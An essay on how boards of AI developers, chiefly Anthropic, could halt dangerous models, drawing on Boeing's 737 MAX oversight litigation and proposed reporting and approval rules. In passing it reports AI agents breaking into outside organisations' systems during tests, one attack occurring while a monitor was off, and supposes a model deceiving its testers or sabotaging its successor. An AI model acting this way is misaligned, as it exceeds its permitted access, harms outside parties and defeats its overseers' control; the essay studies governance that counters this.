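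The trust would need to find replacements before removing any directors. Suppose a board has seven directors, four of them Class T, and two of those four side with the chief executive against a halt. If the trust removes those two first, it has two directors left against three whom the founders chose. Unless the company's rules provide otherwise, the founders' side then has a majority. To avoid this, the trust has to recruit two people who are willing to join a company in the middle of a dispute, and it may have to do so without the executives noticing.

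The trust has been slow to fill board seats so far. An earlier version of the company's charter, discussed in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, phased in the trust's majority. The final stage was due by the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, dates the majority to 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. That was more than two and a half years after Anthropic announced the trust, and it may have been late. A comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* suggests that Anthropic had raised over $6 billion by November 2024. If the board made its determination then, the deadline was in July 2025. A training run may last a few months, so the trustees would do well to keep a list of possible directors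 who have already agreed to serve.

The founders have some influence over who joins the board apart from their votes. Because the trust can elect a majority of the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, and its nominating committee need not be fully independent. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on the committee, where she will help run the company's own search for board members. The trust still elects the Class T directors.

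### How founders and employees could change the trust

Changing a Delaware company's charter normally takes a proposal from the board and a vote of the shareholders. A class of shares also gets its own vote on a change that would harm its rights. The trust could ordinarily use that class vote to block the loss of its powers, so overruling it would require another procedure already written into the company's documents.

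Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders cannot overrule the trust alone but can do so with the employees. The employees would vote their Class E shares, which, according to Popular AI, carry votes on "specified protections". The founders would first have to agree among themselves how to vote the Class F share and then win over the employees.

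Many people join Anthropic because they care about safety, and they might refuse to weaken a trust that exists to protect it. But most of them also own shares or expect to, as OpenAI's staff did when 97% of them signed the letter demanding a new board. If the trust's directors halted a valuable model, employees would be voting on whether to limit the trust while they had money at stake and their managers probably opposed the halt. A secret ballot held after a delay of a few months would better show what they believed.

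The trust was also open to challenge before the share sale, but from investors. The critique *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that preferred Anthropic's governance to OpenAI's, although a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the arrangement. If the founders and employees now hold that power instead, the trust is safer from investors who want quick profits but less able to resist the people it is supposed to supervise.

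### Who can halt a model

Shareholders do not vote on training runs, so the Class F share gives the founders no direct say over whether one continues. The founders control models mainly through their jobs. The chief executive can order a halt, and so can a majority of the board. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience may be useful, because drug companies have to decide whether to stop a clinical trial when early results look bad. But the committee's name does not show whether it can stop a training run, and it is also uncertain whether OpenAI's committee can.

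Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. Under the version in force until February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model could go ahead. They had to send their decision and the reports behind it to the board and the trust before proceeding. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

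This gave directors and trustees much better information than OpenAI's board had before the launch of ChatGPT. They would know about a major model before its release and could read the case for it. But they received the reports after the executives had decided, and the trustees had no vote on the decision. McCandlish and then Kaplan served as Responsible Scaling Officer, so the officer who was meant to check the chief executive was a fellow founder.

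Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened the commitment to pause. Anthropic had previously pledged to stop developing a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for the change is that a halt prevents much less harm if another company continues the same work.

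The change still makes it harder for a director to obtain a halt. Under the old pledge, the director had to persuade colleagues that the safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, an executive can agree that they are inadequate and reply that Anthropic is not far enough ahead to stop. The directors would then need to know how advanced OpenAI's and Google's models are, including unreleased ones. Anthropic's executives can only estimate this, but their estimate will be better than the directors'. A board could ask them for a written estimate every few months, before a decision about any particular model depends on it.

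The trust may have one way to check what the executives report. *The Filing*, an essay by thesythesis.ai on a site for software developers, states that the trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and has a say in who the reviewers are. If that is right, it may be the trust's most useful power short of replacing directors, because trustees with no technical staff could get an expert opinion from outside the company.

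Anthropic's board may soon need its power to order a halt. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic told investors in an amendment of 2 November that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this kind of acceleration the core of the business plan, since Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, a director who wanted to slow it down would be opposing the company's main strategy as well as one training run.

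A long halt would also be expensive. Rijo reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, almost all of it on computing power and data centres. At its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, the company would take about 13 years to earn that much. It could use idle computers to serve existing models or do safety research, so a halt would not waste all the money. But larger commitments make the company more reliant on revenue from each new model.

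Anthropic paused some work in the summer of 2026, after its models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests. It halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. It is unclear whether Amodei, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the directors made these decisions. If the executives chose to pause, the episode, like OpenAI's pauses, provides little evidence about what the board could do against their wishes. Anthropic could answer the question by publishing the date the directors and trustees first heard about the break-ins.

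### The founders as stewards

Anthropic justifies the Class F share by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have all stayed at Anthropic since. The share protects them from investors who might prefer faster growth. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that the share also makes it harder to force through an unwanted merger or vote directors out (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*). Anthropic also warns investors that it may delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. If it did so and the share price fell, shareholders who objected could not elect a board to reverse the decision.

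This argument is sound but limited. The trust already protected most of the board from investors, so the Class F share mainly protects the founders' own seats and gives them control over shareholder resolutions. It also helps the trust if the founders use it to block investors who want to abolish the trust, but for that the founders must keep supporting a body that can dismiss them from their jobs.

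Each founder's Class A holding was worth about $18 billion at $74 a share, the middle of the price range. A halt that cut the share price by 10% would cost each of them about $1.8 billion on paper. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would reduce the personal loss to about $360 million. Giving away shares would not reduce their votes, because a founder who gave away even 98% would keep an equal say over the Class F share. This arrangement helps a founder who wants to put safety ahead of profit, but it also means that a founder could lose almost all financial interest in the company and still help to control it for decades.

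Critics worry most about how long that could last. The founders, who have worked together for more than five years, can outlast individual trustees. The first five trustees, announced in 2023, were Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil "Buddy" Shah, Zach Robinson and Paul Christiano, who has since joined OpenAI's safety committee. By October 2026 only Shah remained. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who had joined in June; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October. The fifth seat was empty.

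Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety research, although it is one of the fields in which Anthropic wants trustees to have expertise. The four are probably well qualified for the trust's main job, which is to choose capable directors. They would be less qualified to decide that the directors had misjudged a technical risk, which is when the trust would have to overrule them. Filling the empty seat with a safety researcher would partly answer the objection.

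Anthropic's supporters can answer that power is less concentrated there than at companies with one dominant founder, since Amodei needs three of the other six founders to agree with him. But this requirement restrains him very little if the founders nearly always vote the same way. Two of them are siblings, several worked together before Anthropic existed, and the company presents their unity as a reason to trust them.

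The strongest reason to doubt the trust is what happened at OpenAI in 2023. No shareholder could remove OpenAI's directors either, but they still lost within five days because the staff and Microsoft opposed them. Anthropic's Class T directors have similar legal protection and are vulnerable to similar pressure. Amazon and Google have no general votes, but Anthropic depends on them for computing power and could not easily replace them. If the directors dismissed Amodei, the other founders might leave with him and take much of the research staff with them. The founders would eventually lose the Class F share if they left, which gives them a reason to stay, but that later loss would not help the board keep the company running the week after they left.

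### Meta's single controlling shareholder

Mark Zuckerberg alone has the control at Meta that Anthropic's founders have only as a group. He owns less than 15% of the company but controls more than half of the votes through special shares. This arrangement is common, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Snap has it too. Meta has no trust that elects directors, so Zuckerberg can replace any who oppose him. Its board could legally vote to dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then elect a new board to bring him back.

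Shareholders who think such a board has failed can sue. In 2012 Facebook agreed to a Federal Trade Commission order to protect users' privacy, and in 2019 it paid a $5 billion penalty for breaking it. Shareholders accused Zuckerberg and other directors and officers of failing in their oversight duty, and wanted them to repay the company about $8 billion for the penalty and related costs. The defendants settled for $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of the trial and before Zuckerberg testified, so the court never decided whether the directors had done their job. Zuckerberg kept his votes, and the settlement came years after the privacy failures that a more independent board might have stopped.

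In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times notes that Meta had resisted activist shareholders on these issues at its annual meetings for years. Their proposals could not pass without Zuckerberg's support. Public shareholders who made a safety proposal at Anthropic would depend just as much on its founders' votes, but they could also take their evidence to the trustees, who can replace most of the board.

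## Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Most of what outsiders know about AI companies' boards comes from testimony and press reports. Boeing's shareholders obtained much better evidence about their company's board after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. They used a Delaware law that lets shareholders inspect some of a company's records, and Boeing gave them more than 44,000 documents, including board minutes and directors' emails. No lawsuit against an AI company has yet made a board's records available to this extent. According to these records, Boeing's directors could have acted against a dangerous product but relied on their chief executive to tell them whether it was dangerous.

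### The aircraft and the training promise

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and a false reading could trigger it repeatedly while the pilots struggled to climb. Before the first crash, most pilots did not know MCAS existed.

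Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator sessions, or $150 million on Southwest's first order of 150. Boeing therefore had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. In January 2021 it agreed to pay a $243.6 million criminal penalty to resolve a charge connected with the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) evaluation of the aircraft.

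### What the board's documents contained

In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, let the shareholders' case against the directors go ahead. Her opinion, *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), sets out what the complaint alleged from the documents. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to treat the complaint's factual claims as true and draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour. No director had yet testified, and the court never held a trial.

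According to the complaint, no board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk, but it concentrated on financial risk and its charter did not mention safety. Several of Boeing's customers, including Southwest and Delta, had board safety committees. Boeing's directors had no regular agenda item for safety, and they discussed the MAX mainly in terms of its cost, production rate and competition with Airbus.

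Boeing's internal safety review groups reported to managers, and employees' safety complaints had no established route to the directors. The board received occasional, mostly favourable reports from management and relied heavily on the account of Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive. Zurn inferred that the board had not held regular safety discussions, because such a large set of documents contained no record of them.

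Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, later told Congress that he had recommended halting production in June 2018 because overworked staff were making mistakes. He said he wrote to Muilenburg that December and to the directors in February 2019. He was worried about the quality of the factory's work, not MCAS, so the board could not have learned the cause of the first crash from him. But a regular summary of safety complaints would have brought his warning to the directors months earlier.

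Boeing's directors had a reasonable excuse for leaving safety to others, because the company employed thousands of engineers and the FAA had certified the MAX as safe. Most outside directors could not have found a flaw in flight-control software by reading about it, but they could have asked which new systems depended on a single sensor. A safety committee with one or two aerospace engineers on it would probably have known to ask that.

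### From the first crash to the second

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Boeing's directors had 132 days between the crashes to consider grounding the 737 MAX.

| Date | What happened | What directors could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 November | Boeing warns airlines about false sensor readings, and the FAA issues an emergency directive | Met at once and asked which system had pushed the nose down |
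| Mid-November | The press reports that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS, and Muilenburg tells directors this is wrong | Questioned the engineers without him |
| 23 November | The board holds its first call about the crash, with attendance optional | Voted on whether to suspend deliveries and recommend a grounding |
| 17 December | The board raises the dividend and authorises share buybacks of up to $20 billion | Asked how many more crashes Boeing expected before it fixed MCAS |
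| February | The board postpones its own investigation until the official ones have finished | Hired outside engineers |
| 13 March | The FAA grounds the MAX, three days after the second crash | |

Boeing could stop delivering the 737 MAX and advise airlines not to fly it, though it could not ground aircraft that airlines owned. The directors could have voted for both measures on the November call, 107 days before the second crash. The complaint alleged that they instead followed Muilenburg in treating the first crash largely as a public relations problem.

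In early December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every two or three years. The estimate would have helped the directors decide, but it became public only a year later. It was an average over decades and a much larger fleet, so the risk over the next few months looked considerably lower. The FAA decided that its directive to pilots was enough until Boeing had new software ready, and it let the MAX keep flying.

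That decision is the directors' best defence. Regulators seldom ground an airliner after one crash, and the board would have needed strong evidence to overrule both its engineers and the FAA. But the complaint alleged that the directors made no serious attempt to find out whether a grounding was necessary, so it did not depend on showing that they should have ordered one.

The directors dispute part of this account. David Calhoun, then the lead director, told reporters in 2019 that the board had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the plane. Zurn concluded from the documents before her that these statements were false. The directors replied in the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that she had seen only a "partial record" and that the complete transcripts of Calhoun's interviews would help their case.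 The case settled before the court could test that claim.

The board had the power to dismiss Muilenburg, the chief executive, at any time. It used that power in December 2019, nine months after the second crash, and Calhoun succeeded him.

### When directors are liable for poor oversight

Over about 25 years, Delaware's courts developed a narrow test for whether directors have breached their duty of oversight. Directors are not liable just because a company's product kills people or because they supervised badly.

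The duty comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over allegations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure their company has a reporting system. He made liability hard to establish, requiring "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight". In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions, Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach. Shareholders can since argue either that directors set up no reporting system at all, or that they had one and deliberately ignored its reports. The bank's directors won because they had a reasonable system, even though it had missed the transactions.

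Under both arguments, the shareholders have to prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even extreme carelessness is not enough. Delaware companies may protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most do, but they cannot protect them from paying damages for bad faith.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders could sometimes meet this test. Three people had died after eating ice cream contaminated with listeria from Blue Bell Creameries. Blue Bell's managers followed some food safety regulations, but the board had no safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety, and did not receive reports of contamination. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the board of a company that makes only ice cream must have a way to monitor food safety, which it called "mission critical". The managers' compliance with regulations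 did not show that the board was overseeing food safety.

Aircraft safety is just as central to Boeing, and Zurn followed *Marchand* closely. She ruled that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no system for monitoring safety and that it had ignored the Lion Air crash as a red flag. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, place her ruling in a series of decisions that left independent directors facing possible personal liability after product safety disasters.

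### The $237.5 million settlement

The two sides settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, and Zurn approved the deal early the next year. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the shareholders, calls it the largest cash settlement of a Caremark claim in the Delaware court. The shareholders had sued on Boeing's behalf, so the money went to the company, less the lawyers' fees and expenses (The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit*). The directors' insurers paid it, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*. The sum was also small beside the roughly $20 billion the crisis cost Boeing, so the threat of such a suit may not frighten directors much.

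The terms on governance probably mattered more. Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, to have at least three such directors in total, and to write the separation of the chief executive and chair roles into its bylaws. It also agreed to keep an ombudsperson for five years to hear employees' safety concerns. But the ombudsperson reports to the Chief Aerospace Safety Officer, an executive. The lawsuit had alleged that safety complaints stopped at management, and under these terms an executive still receives them before any director does. A right to contact the safety committee directly would have been a simple improvement.

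### Officers must pass warnings upward

At first, the oversight duty was clearly established only for directors. Zurn's 2021 ruling let the claim proceed against Boeing's directors but not its officers. The 2023 McDonald's ruling extended the duty to officers, in a case against David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources. Shareholders accused him of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself.

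In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery reasoned that a board can receive timely information only if the officers who run the company supply it. Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non-Director Corporate Officers* explains that officers have a duty to report credible red flags within their own areas of responsibility, so a head of human resources need not look for flaws in the accounts. The chief executive has the broadest duty because the role covers the whole company.

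The same lawsuit also shows how much protection directors have when they respond to a warning. Goodwin (2023) reports that five weeks after the ruling on Fairhurst, the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors. They had known about the harassment and had taken steps against it. Courts presume that such a response is made in good faith, even if it works badly.

An officer who hides a danger from the board may still have little to fear from shareholders. The claim against the officer belongs to the company, so the directors normally decide whether to bring it. Shareholders can take over only if enough of the directors could not judge the matter fairly, for instance because they probably face liability themselves. This rule makes sense, because misled directors have good reason to sue. But they may also depend on the officer to run the company, as Tesla's directors believe they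 depend on Musk, and may decide that a lawsuit would do more harm than the concealment did.

### Applying the duty to an AI developer

No Delaware court appears to have applied the oversight duty to the safety of a frontier AI model. *Marchand* suggests the duty would apply, because model safety is as central to a company that only makes AI models as food safety is to an ice cream maker. A board that received no safety reports and did not regularly discuss safety would be in a weak legal position.

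Most large AI developers could easily avoid that position. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, meets and reviews models before release, which would probably defeat a claim that the company had no reporting system. Shareholders would then have to show that the directors ignored a red flag, which is harder at an AI company because many of the dangers don't involve breaking the law.

Zurn (2026) gives the clearest recent explanation of the difficulty in a second Boeing case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The opinion distinguishes legal compliance from business risk, the ordinary uncertainty that comes with a company's plans. Directors may not knowingly break the law, but they have wide discretion over business risk. Delaware's courts have never held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk, although Zurn cites an earlier opinion that left open the possibility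 in an extreme case.

Suppose an AI company's directors learn that a new model deceives its testers in 5% of trials, and they approve further training because a rival is close behind. If no law forbids this, a court would probably treat it as a business decision, even if a safety researcher would call it reckless. That changes if the company has a legal duty to report the result and the directors knowingly let it go unreported. A law that requires safety reports therefore also strengthens the directors' oversight duty, because it turns part of a business risk into a legal one.

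Shareholders would have their best case after a repeated incident. Suppose directors hear that the company's agents broke into another firm's computers during a test, do nothing, and the agents do it again six months later. The first break-in would be a red flag for the second. Zurn requires the warning and the later disaster to be similar, so a report that staff had mishandled customers' data would not count as a warning about escaped agents. The directors would also have a good defence if they had ordered new safeguards after the first break-in and the safeguards had failed.

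This law protects directors who never hear the warning. If an AI company has a reasonable reporting system but its engineers or executives hide a break-in from the board, the directors have not ignored a warning. The officers may have breached their own duty, but the board would normally decide whether to sue them.

The duty also has limits that changing the reporting system would not remove. Shareholders who win recover the company's losses, not the public's. They can sue only after the damage has happened, so a lawsuit cannot stop a training run. The duty also depends on a shareholder being willing to sue. Boeing's shareholders included public pension funds, and Anthropic's probably do too since its share sale. OpenAI's investors are fewer and closer to the company, and its nonprofit has no shareholders.

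### Shareholders' access to board records

The first Boeing complaint could be so specific because the shareholders got Boeing's records before they sued. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) credits section 220 of Delaware's company law, which lets shareholders inspect records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Without the records, they would have had to guess what happened in board meetings, and a court would probably have dismissed their case for lack of detail.

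Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. Shareholders can now usually get only certain formal records, including board and committee minutes, annual financial statements and the materials that directors received in connection with actions they took. They generally cannot get emails. They must also describe their purpose and the records they want in more detail, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. A court can order more if a company lacks basic records such as minutes, or if shareholders show a compelling need and produce clear and convincing evidence that the extra records are necessary.

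Companies had good reasons to ask for limits. Boeing's documents ran to more than 630,000 pages, and a company has to pay lawyers to find and review such documents even if the suspicion proves baseless. However, some of the strongest evidence against Boeing's directors came from emails, including Muilenburg's messages to them after the Lion Air crash. Under the new rules, shareholders could still use minutes and agendas to show that a board had never discussed safety, but they would find it much harder to show that directors had privately received a warning and ignored it.

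The wording about actions that directors took could hinder a shareholder case against an AI company. Suppose executives show the directors a slide about a dangerous test result and the directors decide nothing. The company could argue that it need not hand over the slide because the slide was not connected with any action. Shareholders would reply that choosing to continue was itself an action, or that the minutes should at least mention the briefing. Until courts settle these questions, directors who want a reliable record of their decisions should have the minutes state what they learned and why they did or did not order a halt.

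The limits affect only what shareholders can see before they sue. If their case survives a motion to dismiss, they can demand emails and question witnesses. But they must already have specific facts about what directors knew to get that far, and those facts are often in the emails.

### The safety committee and the missing bolts

Boeing's directors created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. By 2022 the board had nearly everything that the first complaint said it lacked. The board discussed safety at every meeting. The committee consisted of independent directors with relevant expertise and met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Boeing aimed to tell directors about serious safety incidents within 24 hours, and they received regular updates on Speak Up, the company's programme for employees' safety concerns.

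On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. Boeing's workers had removed all four bolts that held the panel in place to repair rivets, and had not put them back. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening door plugs, and they closed the panel without an inspection or a record that they had removed anything.

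The committee could not have known about four bolts on one aircraft. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, described the mistakes as symptoms of "systemic nonconformance issues", and the directors had received many reports about that wider problem. They knew that Boeing's workforce was inexperienced, that its main fuselage supplier was delivering defective parts, and that workers sometimes certified manufacturing steps incorrectly. In 2023 managers told them that this last problem had stayed "steady" since 2021 and that efforts to fix it had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement".

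Shareholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. She called the reports "yellow flags" because they described general risks that managers were working on, and some of those risks were unrelated to the door plug. Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and she largely agreed. If such reports counted as red flags, shareholders could use a board's thorough reports as evidence against it, and directors would have a reason to ask for fewer.

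She ruled that the shareholders had not adequately alleged bad faith, which leaves open whether the directors supervised the factory well. The annual compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action, but the shareholders could not show that directors knew what these were about. Boeing's later plea agreement with prosecutors, which a federal court rejected for other reasons, stated that since 2019 the FAA had taken numerous actions over Boeing's policy on removals. Workers had failed to record this kind of step on the door plug. A committee member who asked to read the letters might have found the problem before the accident.

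Complaints from employees may again not have reached the board. The shareholders described several cases of alleged retaliation against whistleblowers and quality inspectors, but they did not allege that directors knew about them. Directors did learn that reports to Speak Up had fallen in 2023. This could have meant that employees had fewer concerns or that they were more afraid to report them, and the committee could have found out which by interviewing a sample of factory workers in private.

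Boeing did change its production plans in response to some of these warnings. Managers had planned to build 38 MAXs a month by the end of 2022, but moved that target to mid-2023 when staffing, quality and supply problems persisted. The committee met within a day of the accident, and some of its members were to join an inspection of the factory less than two weeks later. This was far quicker than the board's response to the Lion Air crash, when directors waited 25 days for an optional call.

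The strongest restriction still came from outside the company. On 24 January the FAA stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production, in effect capping it at 38 aircraft a month. The factory paused work the next day so staff could focus on quality. An FAA audit then alleged 97 instances of noncompliance, and the agency refused to lift the cap until it was satisfied with Boeing's quality control.

Boeing's directors had the formal authority to impose a similar cap before the accident. They also had figures to base it on, because managers had told them that two years of effort had not made incorrect certifications less common. The directors could have decided in 2022 to bar any increase in production until these errors had fallen for two consecutive quarters. Managers would then have had to bring the committee the figures and ask permission to speed up, and the directors would not have had to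 decide which of many yellow flags justified a halt.

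## Rules that inform a board and make a halt order hold

An AI company could copy all of Boeing's reforms and still depend on a regulator to impose a limit. Its directors also need to hear about dangers that executives haven't raised, and need rules that make a project wait until the board decides. Most such rules already exist in another industry, in state law or at an AI company, but a determined executive could get around nearly all of them.

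### Getting warnings to directors

Internal auditors check whether staff follow the company's rules and whether the rules work. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that companies building the most advanced models should have an internal audit team. The team would be independent of senior managers, report directly to the board and be a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether auditors can recognise bad practices.

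Auditors can do much of this work without judging whether a model is dangerous. One of OpenAI's main monitoring systems did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. If a company's monitor is off in one test out of ten, an auditor who reads the logs of 20 randomly chosen tests has an 88% chance of finding at least one unmonitored test, and can tell the directors the same week.

Few AI companies mention internal audit in their safety policies, so there is little direct evidence of how well it would work at these companies. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft their highest score for internal audit, 50%, because its policy is subject to "independent internal audit", but they could not tell whether the auditors would assess the risks or only check that staff had followed procedure.

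An executive can weaken internal audit without obstructing it, by cutting its budget or steering it towards harmless topics. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing outside supervisors by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension", and the test works just as well for internal auditors. If the answer is the chief executive, the auditors will probably avoid unwelcome findings. The directors should appoint the head of audit, set that person's pay and approve any dismissal.

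Audits mostly cover finished work, so directors also need someone who follows projects from day to day, such as a safety lead who meets them privately on fixed dates, without the chief executive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the nearest existing post. In Stelling and colleagues' ratings, only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail, and its staff could report breaches of the policy to that officer anonymously. But it is unclear from the ratings whether the officer's job is to make decisions or to challenge them. If the officer approves a training run and then reports on it to the board, they are assessing their own decision.

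NASA is stricter about software whose failure could kill astronauts. A separate team with its own managers and budget checks it. A safety lead who depends on the chief executive for staff and pay has none of this independence, even with a standing invitation to board meetings.

California already requires one way for employees' warnings to reach the board. Under the state's law on frontier AI, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must give certain employees an anonymous way to report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's transparency rules. The developer must update the employee monthly on the investigation and, at least once a quarter, share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

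In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI considers the quarterly reports the channel's most important feature because they give the board an accurate overview of employees' concerns. That seems a little generous, since directors see only the concerns that somebody submits. But such reports would have been a clear improvement for OpenAI's board in 2022, which heard nothing about Murati's complaints.

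The main weakness is delay. If a company briefs its directors once a quarter, a warning that arrives at a random point in the quarter takes about six weeks on average to reach them. In 2026, about two weeks passed between the day OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation and the attack on Hugging Face. A quarterly briefing has only about a 15% chance of falling within a given two-week period. Directors could fix this by asking to receive each report when it arrives.

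An executive also keeps some control over the reporting channel. The company investigates each report and writes the response, so directors read the warning alongside management's answer. If a report accuses an officer, the company need not share it with that officer, but the text does not expressly forbid doing so. A report that describes a dangerous test without blaming anyone goes to the chief executive as well as the board.

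Many people are not eligible to use the channel. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law's extra protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents, and that nobody knows exactly who they are. Contractors, who do much of the testing, are not covered. An employee may use the channel in good faith but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation, so someone who makes a sincere report on thin evidence could be unprotected. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a large developer, though the employee can also sue.

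Illinois will have a similar channel from January 2027. California's SB 53 already requires the monthly updates and quarterly reports, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note, presents the Illinois channel as going further. Illinois may be weaker on one point, because the note describes the Illinois reports to directors as summaries, and the person who writes a summary chooses what to leave out.

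### Approval before training and internal use

A release veto would not have stopped the July attack, because the agents were still in testing. To cover earlier stages, a board can list the steps that need its consent. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short published list for an outside supervisor, which a board could adopt. The list covers starting a training run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment).

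This list leaves out much internal deployment. A new model that writes code for the company's researchers might never leave its systems, yet it could insert flaws into the next model. A fourth approval point, before staff first use a new model widely, would cover such cases.

Directors can use SB 53 to strengthen such a list. The law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it reviews risks before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". It does not say who must review them, so a company can comply by leaving the review to the chief executive. But the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. If directors wrote their approval points into the framework, an executive who ignored them would also expose the company to a penalty.

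The executive could respond by changing the framework. AGORA's text requires a company to publish a material change and its justification within 30 days, so publication could come after the training run has started. The directors would need to keep authority over changes for themselves, as Anthropic's board did for its Responsible Scaling Policy.

OpenAI's framework goes further than most on paper. It lets the board "reverse a decision" by the company's leaders, and the passage that Stelling and colleagues quote does not limit this power to releases. The board can use it only if the directors hear about the decision. A staff body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the framework also lets OpenAI's leaders decide without the group.

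An executive could also avoid a computing threshold by dividing training into stages. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, three stages of 4 × 10²⁵ each fall below it but together exceed it by 20%. The definitions in the California and Illinois laws prevent this by counting the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A board could copy that wording in one sentence.

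The list of decisions that need the board's approval has to stay short. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Directors who had to approve all of them would end up doing so without real scrutiny. For the smaller decisions, it should be enough to keep a written record of who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The directors or their auditor can then read a sample of these records.

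### Continue unless stopped, or stop unless approved

A board can let a project run until the directors vote to stop it, or it can require their approval before the project starts. The directors have the same formal authority either way. But if the project runs by default, the directors have to act to stop it, and delay benefits an executive who wants to continue. If approval is required first, the executive has to seek it, and the project can't start until the board votes.

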